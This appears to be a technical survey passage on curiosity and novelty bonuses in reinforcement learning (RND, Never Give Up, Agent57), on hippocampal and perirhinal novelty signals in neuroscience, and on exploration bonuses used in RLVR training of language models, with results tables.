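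In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and chose to filter the features instead. Hou and colleagues have since built Learning Progress Monitoring, a method for images that uses two networks. One is an ordinary forward model, and the other learns to predict how large the forward model's errors were before that model's latest update, much like Schmidhuber's confidence network. The reward is this expected earlier error minus the present error, both on a logarithmic scale. For the coin, once the forward model predicts 0.5, the expected and present errors are equal and the reward is zero.

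Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the new forward model with a single earlier one can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. They also prove that, under their assumptions, this cannot happen when the comparison is with the expected error. A related method called γ-Progress keeps a copy of the old model. In the version used in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each update.

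Agents with Learning Progress Monitoring explored more states in a noisy maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with earlier methods. However, the method compares errors on a logarithmic scale, so an agent gets the same reward for halving a tiny error as for halving a large one. If the lamp's error fell from 0.0025 to 0.00125, the agent would receive the same reward as for a fall from 0.25 to 0.125. An agent could therefore keep improving predictions that are already good enough. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

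### A comparator in the hippocampus

Neuroscientists have proposed that the hippocampus also compares predictions with what happens. Lisman and Grace (2005), in *The Hippocampal-VTA Loop*, suggest that an area called CA3 recalls stored sequences of events and predicts what comes next. It sends this prediction to a neighbouring area, CA1, which also receives information about the present directly from the cortex. If the two differ, CA1 produces a mismatch signal.

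This signal would reach the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area (VTA) indirectly. CA1 excites the subiculum, an output region of the hippocampus, and the subiculum excites the nucleus accumbens. The accumbens inhibits the ventral pallidum, which normally inhibits the dopamine neurons, so a mismatch releases them from inhibition.

The evidence for this route is fairly strong. When rats entered a part of their cage that had been closed to them, dopamine rose in the accumbens. Silencing neurons in the subiculum with a toxin almost completely prevented the rise, and stimulating the subiculum caused dopamine release without any novelty. The evidence that CA1 makes the comparison is weaker, and Lisman and Grace acknowledge that the site is uncertain. Because the rats' surroundings were new, their response also does not show whether the signal depends on a failed prediction or just on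 the absence of a memory.

Mismatch alone may not produce a burst of dopamine. It makes more dopamine neurons active, but to fire in bursts they also need excitation from the pedunculopontine nucleus, a brainstem region that responds to salient events. Stimulating this nucleus and the subiculum together nearly tripled the number of dopamine neurons firing in bursts. If bursts require both inputs, that might explain why the small new light in Schultz's experiments hardly affected dopamine neurons. By contrast, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module rewards any error in predicting its features, whether or not the event matters to the agent.

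### Violated predictions and new sequences

Dharshan Kumaran and Eleanor Maguire tested the comparator in people with an imaging experiment, which Gross (2006) describes in *How the Human Brain Detects Unexpected Events*. Participants saw four new objects in a row and, after a short delay, saw them again in the same order (A, B, C, D), in an entirely new order, or in a half-new order with the last two reversed (A, B, D, C). The objects were equally familiar in all three cases, so only their order could be new.

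While A and B appeared in their old places in the half-new order, the hippocampus responded as it did to a repeated sequence. Its activity rose sharply when D appeared instead of C. It responded more to this unexpected change than to an entirely new order, although the entirely new order was more novel as a sequence. The entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus, responded more generally to new sequences. In a separate experiment, people reacted more slowly when the half-new order broke their expectations.

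These results support violated predictions over novelty, but they do not match every forward model. A model that predicted each object only from the one before would make more errors in an entirely new order, such as C, A, D, B. The hippocampus seems to need some confirmation that an old sequence is repeating before it predicts the rest. Suppose that after A and B a person gives C a probability of 90% and D 10%. Seeing D gives 3.3 bits of surprise. If the sequence starts with C, the person may realise that the old order no longer applies and consider the other three objects equally likely. The next object then gives only 1.6 bits.

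Recordings from rats suggest that the comparator may also resist the noisy TV problem. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* describes an experiment by Fyhn and colleagues in which rats learned to find an escape platform in a water maze. Neurons in CA1 fired more when the platform turned up in a new place after the rats had learned its position, but not when the researchers moved it on every trial and the rats had no reliable prediction to violate. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error would earn a reward each time the platform moved unpredictably, so in this respect CA1 behaves more like a learner that has lost interest in outcomes it cannot predict.

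### Specific memories and general knowledge

More recent evidence supports the comparator but casts doubt on its link with the midbrain. Varga, Raykov and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal mismatch signals are based on episodic memories and not schematic knowledge*, scanned people's brains while they watched short films of everyday activities. Each film had a normal version, such as someone putting clothes into a washing machine, and an odd version, in which the person put in flowers. Three groups, each of 30 to 36 people, had watched different things beforehand. The table shows how much more strongly each region responded to the unexpected action than to the expected one, in arbitrary units.

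| Watched beforehand | Unexpected action in the scanner | Hippocampus | Midbrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Odd | No reliable difference | 1.01 |
| Normal versions | Odd | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Odd versions | Normal | 1.13 | 0.45 (not reliable) |

The hippocampus responded when an action differed from a film the person remembered, even if the new action was ordinary. When the person had no memory of the film, it did not respond more to an odd action, such as putting flowers in a washing machine. Varga and colleagues had predicted that it would.

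A forward model trained on years of laundry would make a large error the first time the flowers appeared. In this experiment, the midbrain behaved more like such a model than the hippocampus did. The hippocampus showed no such response on a first viewing, so the midbrain's response is hard to attribute to a hippocampal mismatch signal. However, the analysis of the midbrain was exploratory, and the scanner could not isolate dopamine neurons. The researchers had also told the two groups who watched films beforehand that some would change, so these people may have been looking for differences.

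### What the mismatch signal does

In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the forward model's error is used both to correct the model and to reward the agent for getting into situations that the model predicts badly. Lisman and Grace give the hippocampal signal a role closer to the correction. They propose that dopamine released in response to a mismatch travels back to the hippocampus and helps it store the new information. In rats, a weak electrical stimulus strengthened synapses in CA1 in a new cage but had no lasting effect on them in a familiar one. A drug that blocks D1-type dopamine receptors prevented this strengthening, and a drug that activates them produced it even in the familiar cage.

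Lisman and Grace suspect that the loop exists to protect old memories, because a network that stored everything would overwrite them. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module has no similar mechanism to limit what it stores. The loop may not fully explain how novelty affects memory. *Novelty and Dopaminergic Modulation of Memory Persistence* describes a second source of dopamine for the hippocampus, a brainstem nucleus called the locus coeruleus. Dopamine from this nucleus strengthens memories more broadly, while dopamine from the VTA mainly strengthens memories of the new experience itself.

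The case that a hippocampal mismatch also works as a reward is weaker. The signal does raise dopamine in the accumbens, where dopamine also helps animals learn about reward, and *VTA-forebrain connectivity moderates adaptive behavior* describes the loop as a way for novelty and experience to guide later decisions. Stimulating the hippocampal region makes animals explore more, as novelty does. But a curiosity reward should specifically make an animal return to the places where its predictions failed until it has learned to predict them. The experiments with films and object sequences did not test this, because the participants could not choose what to watch.

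## Errors in predicting a random network, and memory within an episode

An agent that rewards itself for the errors of a forward model can keep flipping a coin forever, because the model can never learn to predict the next flip. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid this by giving the agent a prediction problem with a fixed right answer.

Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers, f(x), with no particular meaning. The predictor network receives the same screen, and training makes its output f̂(x) more like f(x). The bonus is the remaining error:

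rⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor trains only on screens the agent has seen, so it should copy the target well on familiar screens and badly on new ones. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new examples of that second digit. The error was smaller when the training had included more examples of the second digit.

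A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every input, and then nothing would seem new. Burda and colleagues concluded from their experiment with digits that ordinary training does not produce this result. But Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, report that the bonus can collapse on unfamiliar inputs because the predictor extrapolates too well. They replace the random network with a target that varies more in ways the predictor is slow to learn, which improved results in Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

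### What a fixed target fixes

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, a random outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best solution. Only the lack of data indicates novelty. RND avoids errors from randomness and missing information because the output it predicts depends only on the current screen, but imperfect training can still cause errors.

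An RND agent only has to copy the target's output for each picture it sees, so it never has to predict how a coin will land. Once it can copy the output for a picture of heads and a picture of tails, the coin produces no bonus. A television with 32 channels stops producing a bonus in the same way. But a television that always shows new pictures can keep the bonus high, as it can with bonuses based on counts.

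To test the fixed target, Burda and colleagues built a second agent that differed only in that it predicted the random network's output for the next screen. Their version of Montezuma's Revenge sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The second agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. The table shows average scores at the end of training.

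| Game | No bonus | Error about the next screen | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

With 1,024 copies of Montezuma's Revenge running in parallel, the RND agent averaged 10,070 points. One run with 32 copies visited all 24 rooms of the first level and completed the level once, for a best score of 17,500. Part of this success came from the learning algorithm and the amount of play. When Ali Taïga and colleagues later tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm, RND did no better in this game than the older pseudo-counts. RND remains popular because it is simple, and *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*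 (2026) uses it to train language models.

The RND agent also learns separate values for points and novelty, and adds them to get a total. This lets it count future novelty past "game over" while counting future points only up to it. If novelty stopped counting there too, the agent would avoid a risky jump towards a room it had never seen. Points have to stop because the agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat. Letting only novelty continue led the agent to more rooms, but not to a clearly higher score.

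Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent rarely experiences such moments because they are hard to survive. The agent was also poor at long-term planning. To finish the first level, it had to save two keys for the last two doors, but using them earlier brought immediate points, and it only occasionally saved them.

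### An error that behaves like a count

In a simple case, the RND bonus depends only on the number of visits. Suppose the predictor has a separate weight for each state, so that learning about one state does not affect the others. If the target's output for a state is 1, the predictor starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error. After n visits the error is 0.9ⁿ and the bonus is its square, 0.9²ⁿ.

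| Visits | RND bonus, 0.9²ⁿ | Count bonus, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| 100 | less than 0.000000001 | 0.10 |

Without squaring, the error would stay close to the count bonus only for early visits. It is 0.35 after 10 visits but 0.00003 after 100. The RND curve is closer to that of the fly's novelty neuron, whose response falls to 44% of its previous size with each presentation. A step size of about 0.34 would make the RND bonus fall at the same rate.

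The better rate depends on how random the world is. If an action always has the same result, one try is enough to learn it, and a bonus that fades slowly makes the agent waste time repeating it. If the results vary, a bonus that fades quickly may lead the agent to give up on a good option too early, as Kolter and Ng showed. After 25 tries, the agent's uncertainty about the average result is still a fifth of what it was after one, while the RND bonus in the example has fallen to less than a hundredth.

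When a real predictor learns about one state, its predictions for other states change too. Suppose the predictor and the random network are both linear, and two states overlap by 0.8 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Once the predictor has fully learned one state, the bonus for the other falls on average to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its starting value, even if the agent has never been there. The error also depends on how often the predictor trains on a screen, which can differ from the number of visits. When Burda and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of the game, they trained the predictor on only about one screen in 32, so that the bonus would not disappear sooner than with 32 copies.

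Lobel and colleagues, who developed the coin-flip counts, point out that nobody can predict how fast the RND bonus will fall, because this depends on how the network learns. On their grid, squares visited equally often could receive quite different bonuses. For familiar squares, the bonus fell faster than 1/√N, as in the simple example. Either this faster fall or the uneven bonuses could explain why RND fell behind coin-flip counts when moves became random, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

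RND is also related to uncertainty. If an agent is trying to learn a function that is zero everywhere, each output of the target network can be treated as a random first guess at that function, which the predictor learns to correct wherever there are data. Where there are no data, the corrected guesses still differ from one another, and the size of the RND error reflects how much. Burda and colleagues therefore interpret the bonus as an estimate of disagreement among many models, similar to the disagreement among the five forward models of Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta.

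### A memory that lasts one episode

A bonus that fades permanently gives the agent no reason to return to a familiar corridor, even if the corridor leads to doors it has not tried. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a memory that starts empty in every episode. At each step, the agent stores a list of features describing the screen. The features come from an encoder trained the same way as the one in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, so they should leave out whatever the agent cannot affect.

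The agent then compares the present features with their nearest neighbours in memory:

r = 1/(√ΣK + c), where K = ε/(d²/m + ε)

Here d is the distance to a stored neighbour, m is a running average of d², and ε and c are both 0.001. The sum runs over the nearest neighbours. An exact match has K = 1 and counts as a full visit, while a neighbour at a typical distance counts as about a thousandth of a visit. The reward is thus a count bonus of 1/√n in which near matches count a little. With ten neighbours, all at a typical distance, the reward is about 10. It drops to about 1 if one of them is an exact match, and to about 0.5 if four are.

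The agent multiplies this reward by a measure of lifelong novelty, which is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its average, kept between 1 and 5. A screen that is new to the agent can therefore earn up to five times the episodic reward, but even a familiar screen earns the full episodic reward the first time it appears in an episode.

Badia and colleagues tested the features in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Each piece of wall had five possible colours, so 20 pieces could produce 95 trillion patterns. The game gave no points, and each episode had a new maze. The agent with learned features explored one branch after another, backtracking when necessary. An agent rewarded by RND alone and one whose encoder had fixed random weights both learned to stay alive but did not explore. They could get new screens by moving back and forth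 between two squares. RND therefore still has a noisy TV problem when the noise keeps producing new observations. The learned features filtered out the colours but, as with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, might not protect the agent from a television that it could control.

Because the episodic reward never fades, it could permanently distract the agent from the game. Badia and colleagues therefore train one network to follow 32 policies, each giving a different weight to novelty, and measure the final score using the policy that gives novelty no weight. The table compares average scores over three runs of 35 billion frames each.

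| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
| RND only | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
| Episodic memory only, one policy | 3,000 | 15,200 | 40,600 |
| Memory and RND, one policy | 8,700 | 9,400 | 60,600 |
| Memory and RND, 32 policies | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

RND accounted for most of the improvement in Montezuma's Revenge, while the episodic memory accounted for most of it in Pitfall!, where the agent had to cross 14 rooms before its first reward. No earlier agent had scored above zero in Pitfall! without human demonstrations or privileged information about the game. Adding RND to the memory seemed to lower the Pitfall! score, though the runs varied too much to be sure. Badia and colleagues suggest that many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, that the on-screen timer makes old rooms look new, and that RND draws the agent towards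 danger.

### Agent57

Never Give Up beat the human benchmark in 51 of 57 Atari games. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, kept its intrinsic reward and became the first to beat the benchmark in all 57 with a single agent. They gave the value of points and the value of novelty a separate network each:

Q = Qᵉ + βQⁱ

The two rewards differ greatly in size and frequency, and a single network had sometimes failed to learn from both. Using a separate network for each reward made training more stable, although in theory both designs learn the same total.

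Agent57 also adjusts how much it explores. At the start of each episode, it chooses one of 32 pairs of novelty weight β and discount factor γ, mostly favouring those that have recently earned the most points, so it explores little in games that need little exploration. Some of the improvement came from changes unrelated to novelty. In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, and the agent needed more stable training and the ability to look further ahead to connect the penalty to the missed gate. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent that uses the same intrinsic reward.

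### Familiarity and recollection

People can also recognise something through either familiarity or recollection. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) gives the example of starting a film and realising you have seen it, without being able to recall how it ends. The sense of having seen it is familiarity, and recalling the ending would be recollection. *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* (Bogacz and Brown, 2003) discusses a model by Norman and O'Reilly in which the neocortex provides familiarity and the hippocampus provides recollection. In monkeys, about a quarter of the neurons in the perirhinal cortex respond strongly to new objects and only weakly or briefly when the objects reappear.

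Never Give Up divides its storage in a similar way. RND spreads its record of all past screens over one set of weights, as a familiarity network does with its synapses. The episodic memory keeps a separate entry for each moment, as recollection seems to require. But the agent uses these entries only to calculate a single number for how familiar the present screen is, not to recall what happened, and it deletes them when the episode ends. Another difference is that RND needs repeated training to register a screen, whereas neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond less to a picture after a single viewing.

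A better parallel may be the mixture of fast and slow neurons that Zhang, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded in monkeys. The fast neurons partly recover between sessions, somewhat like the episodic memory, while the slow ones keep a longer record, like RND.

Recollection also needs far more storage than familiarity. A network of N neurons must reproduce N values to recall a pattern, but needs only a single yes or no to recognise it. A standard recall network of 1,000 neurons has about a million synapses and, according to Tyulmankov, can store about 138 random patterns with few errors. Bogacz and Brown estimate that a familiarity network with a million synapses could recognise 23,000 patterns with 99% accuracy. They also cite a calculation that the human perirhinal cortex could recognise about 100 million pictures. The calculation assumes noise-free neurons with uncorrelated activity,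 so the real number is probably much lower.

### Synapses that weaken with use

Bogacz and Brown compare several models of how perirhinal neurons might detect familiarity. They find an anti-Hebbian model the most efficient. In this model, active synapses weaken, as in the fly's odour filter, and the neuron's other synapses strengthen to keep its overall excitability the same.

Suppose a neuron has four inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a picture activates two of them, so the neuron's response is 2. If the two active weights fall to 0.8 and the others rise to 1.2, the same picture produces a response of 1.6, and a picture that activates the other two inputs produces 2.4. Only some of the neurons should respond to each picture. If all of them did, they would all learn the same weights, and the network could store no more than a single neuron could.

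A Hebbian model can do the same job by strengthening active synapses and passing the result through inhibitory neurons. The Hebbian and anti-Hebbian models perform about equally well when the inputs are unrelated. When the inputs are correlated, as real signals in the brain are, the anti-Hebbian model can recognise up to thousands of times more pictures, because it suppresses the features that many pictures share and leaves those that distinguish them.

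Tyulmankov, Yang and Abbott (2022), in *Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection*, let a computer search for the rule instead of choosing it themselves. Their network received a stream of random patterns and had to report which ones were repeats. Its middle layer responds according to

h = σ((W + A)x + b)

where x is the pattern, W is a fixed set of weights, A is a set that changes with experience, b is a constant and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. After each pattern, A changes to

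λA + ηhxᵀ

The product hxᵀ is large for synapses whose input and output are both active, and λ, which is below 1, makes old memories fade. The search could make η positive, so that use strengthens synapses, or negative, so that use weakens them. It usually settled on a negative value, especially when the repeats came after long intervals, and these networks retained memories for considerably longer. They did so because a familiar pattern hardly excites the middle layer, so it causes almost no further change and overwrites little of what is already stored.

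The search also shaped the fixed weights W so that each new pattern activated only one or a few neurons in the middle layer, which served as its address. A repeated pattern activated the same address, where the weakened synapses cancelled the response. Because old memories faded, the network could run indefinitely. Bogacz and Brown's model, which they had designed for separate learning and test phases, failed on the same stream after about 100 patterns.

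Tyulmankov and colleagues also compared their network with Meyer and Rust's monkeys. In both, a weighted total of the neurons' activity measured familiarity better than a simple total. But the network's neurons fell almost silent for recent repeats, while the monkeys' neurons fired only slightly less. The network's memory was almost perfect up to a certain interval and then failed quickly, while human memory fades gradually from early on.

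### How far the copying network resembles these models

For a linear network with one layer, copying a target and weakening synapses are mathematically the same. Let w* be the target's weights and w the predictor's, so that the error for input x is (w* − w)·x. With a step size of s, training changes w by s × error × x. The difference v = w* − w therefore changes by

−s(v·x)x

This is the anti-Hebbian rule for a neuron with weights v and response v·x. In the four-input example, let the target's weights all be 1 and the predictor's all be 0. The first error is 2. With s = 0.1, the predictor's two active weights rise to 0.2, and the next error is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, the same as the neuron's second response.

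In Tyulmankov and colleagues' network, W corresponds to RND's target and A to its predictor with the sign reversed. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes RND in almost the same way, as a fixed random function plus a trained one that corrects it. In both RND and Tyulmankov and colleagues' network, familiar inputs cause little further learning, and learning about one input reduces the response to similar ones.

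The equivalence does not extend to the deep networks that RND uses in games. They learn by backpropagation, in which the change to an early connection depends on errors calculated in later layers. Tyulmankov notes that this cannot be written as a rule based only on the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects. The anti-Hebbian models use such a rule, which makes them more biologically plausible. Even single-layer RND differs from these models in that it does not strengthen unused connections to compensate, and its memories do not fade at a set rate. Its target is also random, whereas the search shaped W to give each pattern an address.

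One set of weakening synapses would also be enough to explain the recordings from monkeys, without a separate target and copy. Familiarity can even strengthen the response. In *Familiarity Detection is an Intrinsic Property of Cortical Microcircuits* (Zhang, Ju and colleagues, 2017), a simulated patch of cortex responded more strongly to faces it had already received as input.

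## Novelty and curiosity bonuses in training language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To improve its reasoning, developers have it write several solutions to a maths or programming problem, check the final answers automatically, and train it to produce more solutions like the correct ones. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Rewards are sparse, as in Montezuma's Revenge. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) points out that they usually arrive only after the model has written a complete solution, which can be thousands of tokens long.

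The training also narrows what the model writes. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how sampled solutions often collapse onto a few lines of reasoning. The usual test for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never the rest scores 50% for any k, while a model that solves every problem one time in ten scores 10% for k = 1 but 99.9% for k = 64. According to *OrderGrad* (2026), experiments have found that the untrained model overtakes the trained one as k grows.

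### Counting reasoning steps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, add a count bonus to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem and gives each solution an advantage:

A = (reward − group average)/group standard deviation

The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of a solution. If two of eight solutions are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0, the advantage is 1.73 for the correct ones and −0.58 for the others. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

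The method, called MERCI, treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is certain because it is the old text plus the new token. Only the reward is uncertain, and Zhang, Li and colleagues take the variance of the reward estimate to be proportional to 1/N, where N is the state's pseudo-count. The bonus is the square root of the sum of the variances along a solution. For 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, the bonus is 10, whereas adding the square roots of the individual variances would give 100. The theory fits the task only loosely, since intermediate steps are known in advance to earn nothing. In practice, the counts measure how unfamiliar the reasoning is.

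The pseudo-counts come from a coin-flip network attached to a second copy of the language model. At each token, this copy produces a hidden state, a list of numbers from its last layer, and the network predicts 20 coin flips from it. The bonus for a solution of l tokens is

B = √[(1/l) Σ ‖f(hᵢ)‖²/20]

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at token i, f(hᵢ) is the list of predicted flips, and ‖f(hᵢ)‖²/20 estimates 1/N. The sum covers only unbroken runs of tokens whose values are in the top 30%. It also leaves out irrelevant material, such as Python code in a task without tools.

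The program standardises B within the group, sets negative values to zero, and adds at most 0.4 times the result to the advantage. A cap prevents the bonus from raising a correct solution's advantage by more than half, or cancelling more than half of a wrong solution's penalty. In the example, a wrong solution's advantage cannot rise above −0.29. When all solutions fail, the cap is zero, so there is no bonus, even though a new approach would help most then.

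Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on six maths benchmarks. The bonus raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. Average pass@k rose by about two points with both. The largest gain was from 50% to 60%, or three of 30 problems, on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On a benchmark unlike the training data, MERCI's bonus raised GRPO's single-answer accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%. With 16 attempts per problem, however, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved from 94.6% to 82.9%, and adding the bonus raised it only to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

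The filters were essential because, without them, a model can get the novelty bonus by repeating itself, adding pointless code or writing rare characters. When the filter for irrelevant material was removed, average maths accuracy fell to 38.9%, below that of GRPO with no bonus.

### Why hash counts collapsed

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried the hash codes that Tang and colleagues had used on Atari screens. They summarised each problem and its solution as a single embedding, a list of numbers such as the average hidden state, and hashed that. Most solutions got the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between them. Dai and colleagues conclude that a single embedding cannot represent a long chain of reasoning well enough.

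Part of the trouble may be that the solutions' shared features outweigh their differences. For example, two solutions with the embeddings (10, 0.2) and (10, −0.2) are about 2 degrees apart and would share a 16-sign code 81% of the time. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions and never share a code. Dai and colleagues hashed the embeddings without subtracting the average.

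They turned instead to the model's own uncertainty. Their first bonus is the average surprise of a solution's T tokens under the model that wrote it:

B = −(1/T) Σ ln P(token | text so far)

The reward becomes r + ω min(|r|/3, B), where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is a weight. If ω is 1 and the model gave every token a probability of 90%, B is 0.11, so a correct solution earns 1.11 and a wrong one −0.89. If it gave every token 70%, B is 0.36, which the cap reduces to 0.33, so the rewards are 1.33 and −0.67. The reward is therefore highest for correct solutions with low-probability tokens and lowest for wrong solutions with high-probability tokens.

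With Qwen3-4B-Base, this bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. It also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared under ordinary GRPO. But the accuracy gain disappeared when ω stayed constant. The best schedule kept ω high at first and then cut it abruptly.

A constant bonus of this kind creates a noisy TV problem in which the model itself generates the noise. If the model chooses at random between "so" and "therefore", each choice adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total surprise, and it can keep doing this forever. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures surprise under a frozen earlier copy of the model, so that the standard of novelty stays fixed during training, and rewards surprise only in correct solutions.

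Dai and colleagues' second bonus is for PPO, an algorithm that also learns to predict the value of a partial solution. They trained up to 16 value predictors on different samples of the data and rewarded the language model when the predictions disagreed. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 predictors, but only to 46.6% with two. Disagreement fell during training, so the bonus shrank, as a count bonus would.

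They also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, this disagreement approaches a standard count-like bonus. The theorem multiplies the bonus by √((1 − ζ)/ζ), where ζ is the fraction of the data each predictor receives, so the bonus should vanish when every predictor receives all the data. But in the experiments, ζ = 1 worked about as well as ζ = 0.5, so the theorem does not explain the results well. Different starting weights may have been enough to make the predictors disagree.

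### Rewarding unusual hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, also summarise a solution by its average hidden state, but they subtract the group's average first. They then compress the result to 32 numbers, or 128 for the AIME experiment. If h is this list for one solution, its bonus is

hᵀM⁻¹h, where M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h₈h₈ᵀ

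The sum in M runs over the eight solutions in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. The bonus is small if other solutions point in the same direction as h. For example, suppose λ = 1, every list has length 1, seven solutions point the same way and the eighth is at right angles to them. Ignoring the subtraction, each of the seven gets 1/(1 + 7), or 0.125, and the eighth gets 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. This is a count bonus of the form 1/(1 + n), as in Kolter and Ng's algorithm, except that n counts similar solutions in the current group. M resets with each batch, so a solution can earn the bonus even if the model wrote the same thing in an earlier batch.

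The program multiplies the bonus by 0.01 before adding it to the reward, but GRPO can magnify it. If all eight solutions in the example are correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the unusual solution an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. If every solution is wrong, the same calculation would strongly reinforce the model's most unusual mistake. Tuyls and colleagues found that a bonus for such groups hurt performance, possibly for this reason, and removed it.

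They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on MATH, GSM8K and the 2024 AIME. The bonus helped mainly when the model had many attempts at each problem. On the AIME, the model with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. With many attempts, the plain GRPO model scored below the untrained model, while the model with the bonus matched or beat it. Results with the bonus were slightly worse with few attempts. The extra computation made each training step take about 1.37 times as long.

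Tuyls and colleagues also tested the measure without training, by generating a large pool of answers and checking the most unusual ones first. For computer-generated protein sequences, this method took 6.7 checks on average to find one that met standard plausibility scores, compared with 240.3 for random picks. It helped strong language models more than weak ones, and sometimes made the weakest worse. It also failed when the researchers made the model's sampling more random, probably because incoherent answers have unusual hidden states too.

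### Follow-ups and negative results

In 2026, two groups compared such bonuses with DAPO alone. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reran MERCI and a bonus based on random network distillation (RND) on maths problems where the model could use tools. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* describes tests of another RND bonus, given only for correct solutions. The table shows average accuracy on maths problems. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

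| Bonus and study | Base model | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERCI, original study, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| MERCI, original study, DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| MERCI, 2026 rerun | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| MERCI, 2026 rerun | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| CDE, token surprise | Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| CDE, 16 value predictors | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% | 48.6% |
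| RND, 2026 rerun | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% | 21.8% |
| RND, 2026 rerun | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| RND, correct solutions only | Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 62.2% |

MERCI's gain persisted in the rerun, but a simpler bonus did about as well, reaching 23.9% and 53.4%. That bonus is based on how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Counting may therefore add little to the benefit of encouraging variety in general.

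The RND bonus in the last row also slightly lowered accuracy in two other models, Qwen3-1.7B and Ministral-3-3B. It made the wording more varied, and scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions fell below the untrained model's. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* attributes the lower scores to the reward, which measures only maths and so doesn't fall when other abilities get worse.

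The remedy was to give the bonus to a separate "explorer" model. A second model then learned from the explorer's shortest correct solutions and continued training without a bonus. With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy after the same number of training steps was 45.6% for DAPO, 45.1% for DAPO with the bonus, and 48.9% for the two-model method. The two-model method reached 48.1% with Tuyls and colleagues' kind of bonus. Selecting the solutions mattered as much as the bonus. When the second model learned from unfiltered solutions, it did slightly worse than DAPO on the 2024 AIME.

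*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports another negative result. A model that answered questions by searching for documents received a bonus of 0.1 when it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch retrieved. The range of questions it could answer grew less than it did without the bonus. The evidence is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps.

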